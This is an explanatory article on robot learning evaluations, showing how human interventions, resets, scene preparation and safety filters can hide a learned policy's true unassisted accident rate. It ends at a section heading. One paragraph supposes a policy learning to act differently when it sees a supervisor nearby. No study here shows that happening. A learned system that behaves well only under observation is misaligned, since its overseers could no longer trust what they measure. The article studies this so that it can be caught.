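# Telling unreported human help from learned caution in robot learning evaluations

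## What human help and learned caution mean in a robot trial

In robot learning, a machine picks up its behaviour from examples or practice rather than from rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Researchers judge such a robot by running it through a task many times and counting how often it succeeds and how often it hits something. A person usually sets out the objects, watches, and steps in when the robot is about to do damage. A low accident count may therefore mean that the robot learned to avoid accidents or that the person prevented them. If the records leave out what the person did, readers cannot tell which happened, and the difference may only show once the robot runs without that person.

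### Policies, trials and actions

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses, such as camera images and joint positions, into an action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes two main ways to train one. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, receives rewards for desirable actions and penalties for undesirable ones, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training brings the policy's actions closer to the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the main weakness of imitation learning is that small errors add up until the robot is in a situation the demonstrations never covered. Partly for this reason, many current systems have a person take control when the robot goes wrong during training, and the corrections become new training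 data.

A trial, also called an "episode", "rollout" or "run", is one attempt at the task. It begins with a starting arrangement of robot and objects and ends with success, failure, a time limit or a stop. For example, in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a delivery robot to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and walking people. They then tested it on four skills, with 20 trials for each.

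During training, their policy took in the camera images five times a second and output a forward speed and a turning speed. That output is the proposed action. A person with a joystick either left it alone or took over. The executed action is what the robot then did:

- if the person leaves the robot alone, executed action = proposed action;
- if the person takes over, executed action = the person's action.

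Peng and colleagues store both actions and mark whether the person intervened. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer supervises an assembly robot, and the training steps contain the action the robot executed. During a takeover, that action is the installer's, so these steps alone cannot show what the policy was about to do.

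A software safety filter can also replace an unsafe proposed action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. This isn't human help, but it isn't the policy's doing either. Accident counts depend on the actions the robot executes, while whether a policy is cautious depends on the actions it proposes.

### The forms of help

An intervention is a person stopping, replacing or correcting the robot's action during a trial. People can also help before the trial starts or after it ends, without intervening in any action. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's motion, either nearby or remotely. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or permission, and the robot's own software acts on it.

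| Form of help | How it lowers the accident count | How it can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person halts the robot before contact | The button cuts the motors without writing to the log, or the entry looks like a technical fault |
| Takeover | The person's action replaces a dangerous one for a few seconds | The log has it, but the published rate does not set it apart |
| Teleoperation | A person steers, so the policy's errors never reach the motors | The person's commands travel the same route as the policy's |
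| Remote assistance | A distant person tells the robot to wait, or approves a safer route | The message sits in a separate record from the robot's own |
| Physical nudge | A hand turns the arm aside or moves an object out of its way | No sensor registers the hand |
| Reset between trials | Each trial begins in a good state, away from any mess the robot made | People count it as part of the set-up |
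| Clearing the scene | Fewer things remain in the way | It happens before the log begins |
| Easy starts, discarded runs | Hard cases never enter the count, or drop out of it | People regard it as ordinary lab practice |

Human help is unreported if it affected a result but is missing from either the log or the published result.

Human help is hard to record, even for researchers who set out to account for it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a low-cost arm that moves a cube into and out of a tray, and they logged the time, joint travel and human interventions for every attempt. In one session, the software began two attempts while a person was still moving the cube by hand, and it recorded both as successes. Both lasted under two seconds, too short for any policy to finish the task, so Telrandhe and Sharma excluded them. They report that including them would have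 changed the result from 21 successes in 32 attempts to 23 in 34, which doesn't affect their conclusions. A looser protocol could easily have missed the error. Automated scoring doesn't solve the problem because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a learned judge (a model that scores trials from video or logs) cannot detect help that a person gives off camera.

Remote human control is even harder to see. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) let outside teams test policies on a shared fleet of robots over the internet, with each team running its policy on its own computers. The organisers concede that they cannot check what runs on those computers, and that a user could in theory put a human in the loop. Some companies are open about using remote operators. 1X tells buyers of its NEO home robot that an employee will operate it remotely for harder chores, according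 to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The same article describes Tesla's Optimus as "seemingly busted for teleoperation" at a 2025 expo.

A report can also omit human help that the log recorded. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a foot pedal switches control of a robot arm and hand between the policy and a human operator, and the pedal's position labels every time step. Even with a log like this, the published result depends on which figure researchers choose to report, as Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Mulligan*. Their operators supervised a robot arm on three precision tasks, such as putting a pen into a holder with about a millimetre of clearance. Human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, while the best final policies, working alone, completed 76%, 72% and 34% of trials on the three tasks. Ankile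 and colleagues publish both sets of figures and warn that the starting positions differed, so the comparison is rough. Publishing only the 98% would have been accurate but would have left out how the policies performed alone. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report resets and assisted successes separately because "excluding human effort overstates autonomy."

People are probably least likely to report help that they don't think of as help. *ScaleEvals* (2026), a method for testing robots with few resets, uses acrylic barriers to keep objects within the robot's reach. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that the robot never faces an object that has rolled away. The choice of starting positions is a subtler form of help. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester set up the same tasks: people who had collected the training data, newcomers who had only read the instructions,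 and the developers of the models under test. The developers got better results. They watched where the robot succeeded and moved the objects towards those spots, in a way that looked random. The effect of such choices depends on how concentrated the failures are. Ankile and colleagues found one policy with 95% of its failures in 25% of the starting positions, so a tester who avoided those positions, even by accident, would see very few failures.

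Discarding runs can be proper, as with the two hand-moved cubes. It can also leave accidents out of the count, for instance if a collision breaks the gripper and the team discards the run as a hardware failure.

Not every intervention prevents an accident. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Ankile and colleagues note that operators correct the robot before a mistake becomes irrecoverable, so some interventions occur in episodes that would have succeeded anyway. For safety purposes, an intervention is unnecessary if the trial would have ended without an accident even without it. Too much help may also hinder learning, since *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that letting the robot explore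 alone was often more effective than frequent guidance.

### What counts as learned caution

Learned caution is the policy's own tendency to propose safe actions near a hazard while still doing its task, without human help. It should therefore persist when no supervisor is present. A clean accident record can also come from freezing, easy scenes or luck, none of which requires human intervention during the trial.

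If an evaluation counts only collisions, some needless stops will look like caution, because a robot that stands still rarely hits anything. Peng and colleagues guarded against this by failing any trial in which the robot collided or got stuck where it should have kept moving. In their emergency-stop test, a person suddenly appeared in front of the robot and left after two seconds. The robot had to stop at once and then set off again. The policy they trained with human interventions passed all 20 trials. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations passed 12, and it also tended to make emergency stops where it had no reason to stop.

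Evaluations therefore need to report the task result alongside the accident count. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a pair of robot arms that flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. An evaluator noted for each trial whether the robot had collided with anything. One policy completed the task in 15 of 18 trials and another in 4 of 23, and neither had any collisions. The second policy still attempted the task, flipping the pancake every time and then mostly failing to pick it up, but its longer run without a collision doesn't show that it was the more careful of the two.

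An easy scene produces a clean record because the policy never encounters the hazard. Trials in an empty room can't show whether a robot would brake for a child. Small changes in the surroundings can also matter a lot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw a shirt-folding policy fall from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8 after someone reorganised the lab, although the starting arrangements of the shirt matched. Such a result describes a policy in a particular scene and may not carry over to the next one.

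A robot can also avoid accidents by luck. If it has an accident in 6% of its trials, it has about a 29% chance (0.94^20) of getting through 20 independent trials without one. Tests often use 20 trials, but having no accidents in that many is fairly weak evidence of caution.

### The basic relation, and a running example

The assisted accident rate is the number of accidents per trial when people may intervene. The unassisted accident rate is the number per trial when nobody intervenes. Suppose that a robot would have *U* accidents in *N* trials if left alone, and that people prevent *P* of them. Then *U* − *P* accidents remain, and dividing by *N* gives

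(*U* − *P*) / *N* = (*U* / *N*) × (1 − *P* / *U*),

or in words:

**assisted accident rate = unassisted accident rate × (1 − share of accidents that people prevent)**

This holds for the same policy in the same scenes, and it assumes that the helpers cause no accidents. A clumsy takeover can cause one, and *P* must then be net of the accidents helpers cause.

The same assisted accident rate can correspond to very different unassisted rates, depending on the share of accidents people prevented. If the assisted rate is 0.3%, the unassisted rate is also 0.3% if people prevented no accidents, 0.6% if they prevented half, 3% if they prevented 90%, 6% if they prevented 95%, and 30% if they prevented 99%. The most direct way to measure the unassisted rate is a help-withheld trial, in which the testers close every channel for human help except an emergency stop and count any use of that stop against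 the robot.

Unlike interventions, scene preparation such as barriers and easy starts lowers the unassisted rate itself. A team could therefore withhold every intervention and measure that rate accurately, but only for a room where little could go wrong.

In an invented example, a robot runs 1,000 trials under a supervisor, with no safety filter. In 60 of them the policy proposes an action that would cause a collision, so its proposed-hazard rate is 6%. The supervisor intervenes in 80 trials, and each intervention ends the trial. Of these interventions, 57 prevent a collision and 23 are unnecessary. In 3 trials the supervisor misses the danger and the robot collides.

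| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposes a collision | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Policy proposes no collision | 23 | 917 | 940 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Without the supervisor, all 60 collisions would have happened in the 1,000 trials, so the unassisted accident rate is 6%. The supervisor prevented 57 of them, or 95%, which makes the assisted rate 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. An unsupervised policy that had learned caution and proposed only 3 collisions in 1,000 trials would have the same 0.3% rate.

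The operator's log records only 50 of the 80 interventions, so it shows help in 5% of the trials instead of 8%. Even if a reader counts every logged intervention as a prevented collision, the total is 53 collisions in 1,000 trials, or 5.3%, which is below the 6% the robot would have had alone.

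## Why an agent under supervision may not learn caution

The robot in the running example would collide in 6% of its trials without its supervisor. Further training sometimes improves a policy until the supervisor has nothing left to prevent. But when a person prevents an accident, the robot doesn't experience the consequences, so a policy can train for a long time under a good supervisor and still depend on that supervisor at the end.

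### How help hides the cost of a dangerous action

In reinforcement learning, a penalty for collisions only discourages dangerous proposals if the robot carries them out. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the executed action *â* as

***â* = *I* × *a*ₕ + (1 − *I*) × *a*ₙ**

where *a*ₙ is the proposed action, *a*ₕ is the person's action, and *I* is 1 if the person intervenes and 0 otherwise. During an intervention the second term is zero, so the proposed action has no effect on what happens next. Any reward that follows is a reward for what the person did.

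Suppose that the robot in the running example loses 100 points per collision and nothing for an intervention. Its policy proposed a collision in 60 trials, and the supervisor prevented all but 3. The average penalty for a dangerous proposal was therefore 5 points (3/60 × 100) instead of 100. By preventing 95% of the collisions, the supervisor also reduced the average penalty by 95%.

Help also makes different proposals look equally good. Suppose a delivery robot is heading towards a pedestrian and can safely go no faster than 0.2 metres per second. It earns 10 points for each metre per second of executed speed, but if it collides it earns nothing and loses 100 points. A safety filter reduces any faster proposal to 0.2, so the robot earns 2 points whether it proposes 0.2 or 1.

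| Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed with the filter (m/s) | Points with the filter | Points without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | −100 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 | −100 |

With the filter on, proposing 1.0 earns exactly the same reward as proposing 0.2, and more practice won't change that. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many proposed actions lead to the same executed action, so the agent cannot tell them apart by their results. The paper studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, and proves that with these filters, all the unsafe actions lying straight out from one point on the edge of the safe set lead to the same next state and reward.

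This matters because many learners adjust the policy using a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Each update moves the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Beyond the edge of the safe set, the estimate is flat in the direction that leads back to safety, so the updates don't move the policy back. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action after 50 updates. With the filter treated as part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and the filter's corrected version of that action was still not the best safe one. A perfectly accurate critic is the worst case here, because an inaccurate critic's estimate may happen to slope toward safety.

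Human intervention can even make dangerous proposals earn more than safe ones. Suppose someone takes over whenever the delivery robot proposes more than 0.2, and steers around the pedestrian for 3 points. That is more than the best safe proposal earns, so training will favour dangerous proposals.

Preventing accidents also leaves a gap in the training data. If someone always stops the robot a metre from the wall, the data contain no views of the wall from ten centimetres and no examples of which action would still avoid contact there. Alone, the robot may drift into such a position with no relevant practice. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes this gap for simulated robots that share a space. The reward function subtracted 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot, but with the safety filter on, no such collision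 happened in training, so the penalty never applied.

Finally, the critic's estimates apply to the robot and its helper together. Li and colleagues point out that the data come from a mixture of the two, with the policy's action used where the person accepts it and the person's action used everywhere else. A position at the edge of a drop may get a high estimate because someone always turned the wheel there. Although correct for the pair, that estimate is far too high for the policy alone.

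The same paper proves an upper limit on the risk during supervised training. The limit depends on how often the person's own actions are unsafe, how often the person fails to stop an unsafe proposal, and how wide a range of actions the person lets through. It doesn't depend on the policy's own error rate, so it would be the same for a reckless learner as for a careful one.

### A driving simulator with a person at the wheel

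Li and colleagues tested their method, HACO, in a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. In each experiment, one person sat at a steering wheel and took over when danger was close. Each collision with a vehicle or obstacle counted as one safety violation. The agent trained on 50 scenes and was tested on 50 others, where nobody could intervene.

The HACO paper compares HACO with two earlier methods of learning from takeovers. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and training brings the policy closer to the person's actions. IWR does the same but gives the takeovers more weight. Both started from 30,000 recorded steps of human driving and then practised for about 20,000 supervised steps. The paper also compares HACO with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained with a penalty for collisions and no supervisor.

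| Driver | Steps of practice | Violations in all of training | Violations per test episode, alone | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | about 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | about 20,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | about 20,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Human driver | none | none | 0.16 | 98% |

When driving the test roads without human help, HG-DAgger had about three times as many violations per episode as SAC and reached its destination 4% of the time. Counting only violations during training would make it look far safer than SAC, because it had 38 and SAC had thousands.

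The training figures are totals and the test figures are per episode, so the ratio between them is meaningless. The totals also favour the supervised methods, because they practised for much less time. Per 1,000 steps, HG-DAgger had about 1.9 violations and SAC about 2.8. HG-DAgger and IWR each ran only once, because human time was scarce. Action aliasing does not explain HG-DAgger's result, since HG-DAgger copies a person instead of learning from rewards. Li and colleagues think that it learned too little from the few takeovers that mattered. The result does show that a policy that can barely drive can still have few violations under supervision.

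HACO learns from human takeovers without any reward from the simulator. It rates the person's action above the one it replaced, and it penalises the policy when a takeover begins. When Li and colleagues removed that penalty in one experiment, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training, the person had taken over there and driven well, which raised the estimated value of heading for the edge. This explains the behaviour without assuming that the car intended it. In the tests nobody took over, and the success rate was 0%. The collision count rose only to 1.07 per episode, from 0.79 with the full method, because it covered collisions with vehicles and obstacles but not leaving the road.

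Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) had already described this problem in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. In their method, EGPO, a trained driving policy acts as the supervisor. Unless something limits the takeovers, they write, the learner collects high reward under supervision but fails to finish the task on its own. EGPO sets a limit on takeovers per episode and penalizes each one. The penalty rises while the learner exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

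Charging for takeovers can also go wrong. The simplest charge is a fixed one, the same for every takeover. When Li and colleagues tried it, the car stayed at its starting point and never moved. Its test violations fell to 0.42 per episode, against 0.79 for the full method, with a success rate of 0%. (Presumably other traffic ran into it.)

The explanation they offer is that people react late. Suppose that the car accelerates towards a cone, then starts to brake, and the person takes over at that moment and brakes as well. A fixed charge lands on the braking, which was correct. After enough of these, almost anything the car does while moving seems to bring a penalty. HACO instead bases the charge on how much the two actions differ:

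**cost = 1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the person's action)**

If the policy and the person are both braking, the angle between their actions is zero and so is the penalty. If the policy is still accelerating while the person brakes, their actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. The penalty applies only at the first step of each takeover, because that step is most likely to contain the mistake.

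The edge-driving car and the parked car each come from a single run. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### Taking the filter away

A safety filter allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can train a policy with one and then switch it off. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, did this with a simulated robot that crosses a flat area full of obstacles to reach a goal. Their filter uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Here it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter requires

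**rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h***

so the robot may approach an obstacle, but only at a speed that shrinks with the distance. With α = 2 per second, for example, it may approach at 2 metres per second from a metre away and at 0.2 from ten centimetres. If a proposed action breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

Yang and colleagues trained one policy with the filter, one with an extra safety reward that penalised rule-breaking proposals, one with both, and one with neither. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random scenes.

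| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy that trained with only the filter fell from 98.8% to 38.7% when the filter was turned off. That is worse than the 51.4% of the policy that never had any protection, so training with the filter left it less able to cope alone. Results with the filter on don't show this, because the two policies that trained with the filter differ by only 0.2 points when it is on, compared with 54 points when it is off.

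Gadipudi and colleagues found an even larger drop in a harder task. Three simulated robots start on a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side, and four obstacles stand in the middle, so all three have to cross the same crowded space. The researchers trained SAC behind a filter that corrected all the robots' actions jointly, then removed the filter for 300 test episodes. The robots reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of the episodes, having learned almost nothing about avoiding each other or the obstacles.

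One of the study's experiments helps to separate the causes. The researchers replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the safe actions that the robots executed. This avoids giving credit to unsafe proposals that the filter had corrected, and the collision rate without the filter fell to 8.0%. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so removing the aliasing may not explain all of the improvement. But when the researchers put the same policy in a scene with 16 robots, it collided in every episode. A crowd produces close encounters that the filtered training data didn't contain, and learning only from safe actions can't supply them.

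### When the filter stays

A team could avoid all this by never removing the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that such a team need not lose any performance. They assume a perfect filter, which replaces every action that would lead out of the safe region and leaves every other action alone. The argument has two halves:

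- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter turns it into safe behaviour, so the filtered robot can't score higher than the best safe policy.
- Any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available to the learner.

The highest score a policy can reach with the filter in place therefore equals the highest score any safe policy could reach. If training finds a policy that is optimal with the filter in place, the two together form an optimal safe policy.

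Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in training over five runs per task, and its final scores matched or beat those of an unfiltered learner. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, let some violations through.

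*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to games between two robots, such as a contest in which four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a field. The extension requires the same filters in training and in use, and both players must keep to safe actions.

The proof doesn't contradict the collapse in the previous experiments, because it covers the policy and filter as a unit, not the policy alone. In the table of speeds, a policy that proposes 0.2 and one that proposes 1.0 both earn 2 points behind the filter, and both are optimal there. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a practical learner will find the optimum quickly. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing could slow or spoil learning, and that penalizing corrected actions often raised the final score.

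The policy's recklessness may not matter much if the product ships with its filter. The accident record then supports a claim about the policy and filter together, but it no longer does if someone removes, replaces or loosens the filter.

### From a filter to a person

The formula for the executed action is the same whether a program or a person supplies the replacement, so the hidden penalties, the aliasing and the gaps in the data can also arise with a human supervisor. Their severity will differ, because a person filters actions very differently from a program.

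No person meets the conditions of the optimality proof. The supervisor in the running example missed 3 of 60 dangerous proposals, so the combined system was not fully safe. The supervisor also made 23 unnecessary interventions, which prevented the agent from being rewarded for some good behaviour. Unlike a filter, which always applies the same rule, people tire, and Li and colleagues warn that too many demands on a supervisor lead to wrong or late interventions.

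Late human intervention can produce useful training data. An ideal filter acts before the robot gets into trouble, while a person often waits until the trouble is visible. The data then include near-accidents and how the person got out of them, which filtered data lack. The drawback is the misplaced blame that left the car parked at its starting point.

If a supervisor stops a dangerous action sometimes and misses it at other times, the robot sometimes experiences the consequences, so the aliasing is incomplete. But the lesson is noisy and depends on the supervisor's habits. Li and colleagues asked their drivers to try two styles. HACO reached 83% success in the tests with frequent, short takeovers and 40% with rarer, longer ones, although the 40% figure comes from a single run.

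Human supervisors also change the policy's actions more than safety requires. A filter like the one Yang and colleagues used makes the smallest correction that restores safety, so a slightly unsafe proposal leads to a slightly different action. A person who grabs the wheel may do something unrelated to the policy's proposal and keep control for several seconds. This can worsen the aliasing, since a mild mistake and a terrible one may lead to the same rescue. It also gives the learner a stretch of competent driving to copy, which a filter does not provide.

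A robot with cameras may also be able to see its supervisor. Its policy could then learn to act differently when a person stands nearby with a hand on the stop button, because its rewards were different in those scenes. None of the experiments here gave the learner a view of its supervisor. In HACO's main driving tests, for instance, the inputs were the car's own state, directions to the destination and distances to nearby objects. This risk is plausible, but these studies contain no evidence for or against it.

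Given these differences, the 98% collision rate does not predict how often robots that learn under human supervision will collide. It does show that a policy can be far from careful even when its training record is clean.

### Penalties and copied corrections

Help need not prevent learning if something puts the missing information back. One way is to penalise the policy for what it proposed, even though the robot did something else. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common form:

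**penalty = *w* × (distance between the proposed and the executed action)²**

where *w* sets the weight. In the table of speeds, take *w* = 10. Proposing 0.2 still earns 2 points, since the filter changes nothing. Proposing 0.5 now earns 1.1, and proposing 1.0 earns −4.4. The tie has gone, and every step towards the safe speed improves the score. A fixed penalty of 1 point per correction would give both unsafe proposals a score of 1. It would separate unsafe from safe but wouldn't favour 0.5 over 1.0, so a policy far from safety would get little guidance.

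The safety reward in CBF-RL follows the same principle, and the results suggest that the policy learned caution mostly from this reward. With the filter off, the policy trained with both filter and reward succeeded in 92.7% of scenes, and the one trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9%. Chance could easily produce this difference of 8 scenes in 1,000. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training. Training with it may have helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, where the two policies succeeded in 91.7% and 87.6% of scenes. They also ran the method on a humanoid robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. These were demonstrations, so they don't provide an accident rate.

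However, penalties do not always help. Markgraf and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks. Penalties clearly improved performance when the task was to balance a pendulum or a quadrotor, where staying safe and doing well mostly require the same actions. In a navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, they slightly lowered the score with one of the two learning algorithms. Too heavy a penalty could also seriously hurt performance in the pendulum task. These scores measured reward, not how often the policy would have an accident without its filter.

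Gadipudi and colleagues ran their own version of CBF-RL with several robots and got a result similar to the parked car. With three robots and four obstacles, the robots reached at most 13% of their goals, even with the filter still on. Every route through a crowd passes near something, so the robots were penalized whichever route they took. The team tried only three penalty weights, with one run each, so better tuning might have helped.

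Their own remedy is distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the decisions of another. In this case the policy learns to reproduce the filter's corrections, including in situations that the filter had kept out of training:

1. Take a stored scene and place the robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading towards it.
2. Let a simple goal-seeking controller propose an action, and compute what the filter would execute instead.
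3. Train the policy to propose that corrected action itself.

No robot moves during these steps, so nothing can collide. The policy also keeps learning the task from the safe actions the robots executed in training.

With the filter off, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. They still reached between 93% and 100% of their goals, while the filter itself reached only 95% in the hardest scenes. In an ablation on one of those hard settings, robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes without distillation and in none with it. Copying the filter's corrections therefore seems to matter more than the choice of learning algorithm.

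The result has limits. With three robots and four obstacles, a version that sensed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes. The local-sensing version, trained with three robots, collided in 7% of episodes in a scene with 16. The researchers also flew small drones without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights had no contact. In the other flight, the policy's own commands brought two drones into contact in a narrow opening.

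In this study, the researchers also switched the filter off every 10,000 steps to test the policies that sensed the whole scene. These policies collided in almost every test episode at first, but in only about 5% by the end of training. The training record did not show this improvement, because it had zero collisions throughout.

Distillation is harder to apply when the supervisor is human. Each training update used 256 scenes, and a person could label only a tiny fraction of them, while a program can compute the correction for every one.

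HACO is the best evidence here that learning from a person can produce some caution. It had about 30 violations in training, compared with some 2,760 for SAC, and did about as well as SAC when driving alone on the test roads. But Li and colleagues also noticed that their cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, which they attribute to supervisors usually rescuing the car by slowing it down. Some of that slowness may be genuine caution, since it persisted without help and the cars still completed 83% of their test episodes. But because the cars learned it from rescues, they may also slow down where there is no danger, and they may not have learned to handle hazards that require something other than braking.

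## Stating the safety claim and scoring assisted trials

HG-DAgger's car had only 38 violations in all its training, yet it could barely drive alone. "The robot is safe" can mean at least three things, so whether the claim fits this car depends on which one is meant. Good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of "safe"

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the running example |
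|---|---|---|
| System claim: the robot and its supervisors together are safe | The assisted accident rate, with the same supervision as in real use | 3 collisions in 1,000 trials, or 0.3% |
| Policy claim: the policy alone is safe | The unassisted accident rate | 60 collisions in 1,000 trials, or 6% |
| Progress claim: the policy is becoming safer | The unassisted accident rate at two or more points in training, in the same scenes | Unknown, because there is only one set of trials |

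The system claim is the right one if the supervisors will still be there when the robot is in use. The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, are a good example. Robots had an hour to complete eight tasks in a mock industrial disaster, such as driving a car and cutting a hole with a drill. According to New Atlas' *Robots square off at the 2015 DRC Finals* (2015), the teams worked from a separate location over a wireless link that the organisers deliberately degraded.

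In *No Falls, No Resets* (2015), Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe their team's humanoid entry. Theirs was the only team that attempted every task without the robot falling or anyone having to rescue it by hand. But on the first day the robot put a foot down across two cinder blocks, and the remote operators noticed, stopped it and planned a way out. On the second day a forearm failed and the drill, wedged in the wall, pushed the robot backwards. The software detected that the robot was close to falling and froze it, and an operator then recovered it.

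Those recoveries would count against a claim about the robot alone. For the system claim, they are part of how the system is meant to work. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a disaster robot is useless if people have to go in and rescue it, but a remote operator can help without going in. (Their robot ran engineered controllers and not a learned policy, but the distinction is the same.)

A system claim covers only the supervision the team tested. A rate measured with one supervisor per robot doesn't apply to a warehouse where one person watches ten. The claim also has to include the supervisors' own mistakes. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

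The policy claim matters when someone plans to remove the supervisors, give each of them more robots, or use the robot where the connection may drop. It can't be inferred from the assisted results. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measured performance both with and without human help. In its method, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it predicts that it will fail. The paper compared this method with HG-DAgger and with two earlier methods in which the robot asks for help, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, on a simulated task of picking up a ring and threading it over a cylinder.

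| Training method | Success alone | Success with a person available |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

HG-DAgger succeeds alone 57% of the time and ThriftyDAgger 73%, but they look equally good when a person is available to help. SafeDAgger does better than LazyDAgger with help but only half as well without it. The assisted figures come from 20 trials each, so this reversal may partly be chance. Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. These are all success rates, but help can make assisted and unassisted accident rates differ in the same way.

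The progress claim needs the most data, because it compares two unassisted rates. With 100 trials at each point, for example, a drop from 6 collisions to 3 could easily be chance.

### Four ways to score an assisted trial

Suppose the team in the running example knows about all 80 trials in which the supervisor stepped in. To report an accident rate, it has to decide what to do with them.

| Scoring rule for a trial with an intervention | Calculation | Accident rate |
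|---|---|---|
| Count it as safe | 3 / 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Drop it | 3 / 920 | 0.33% |
| Count it as an accident | 83 / 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Report a range | 3 / 1,000 to 83 / 1,000 | 0.3% to 8.3% |

Counting the assisted trials as safe gives the accident rate with human help, which is the right rate for a claim about the system. It underestimates the accident rate of the policy alone by a factor of 20.

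Counting assisted trials as accidents overstates the accident rate, because 23 of them would have ended harmlessly. A cautious reader may prefer overstating the rate to understating it. But the rate also depends heavily on the supervisor. A more nervous one might stop all 60 dangerous trials and 140 harmless ones, and the same policy would then have a measured accident rate of 20%. Teams judged on this rate would also have a reason to tell their supervisors to intervene less, which is dangerous when the robot can hurt people.

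The range avoids guessing. Without the supervisor, the robot would have had the 3 collisions that happened plus one for each intervention that was really needed. The number of needed interventions is somewhere between 0 and 80, so

**accidents / trials ≤ unassisted accident rate ≤ (accidents + trials with an intervention) / trials**

The true 6% lies inside the range. The range is as wide as the share of trials with an intervention, here 8 percentage points, so a team that often helps its robot learns little about the policy from the record. With interventions in only 8 trials, the range would be 0.8 points wide. Estimating which interventions were needed can narrow the range further.

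The range is valid only if the team knows about every intervention, the helpers cause no accidents, and the robot behaves the same in the other trials as it would with nobody watching. It also describes only these 1,000 trials. Adding 95% confidence limits to allow for chance would widen it to between about 0.06% and about 10%.

Since the same trials can give 0.3% or 8.3% depending on the scoring rule, the team should choose the rule before it sees the results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of the behaviour write detailed success criteria in advance and that someone else apply them. They describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three researchers watching called the trial a failure, and one called it a success. An intervention leaves even more room for disagreement, because nobody saw how the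 trial would have ended without it.

### Why dropping trials misleads

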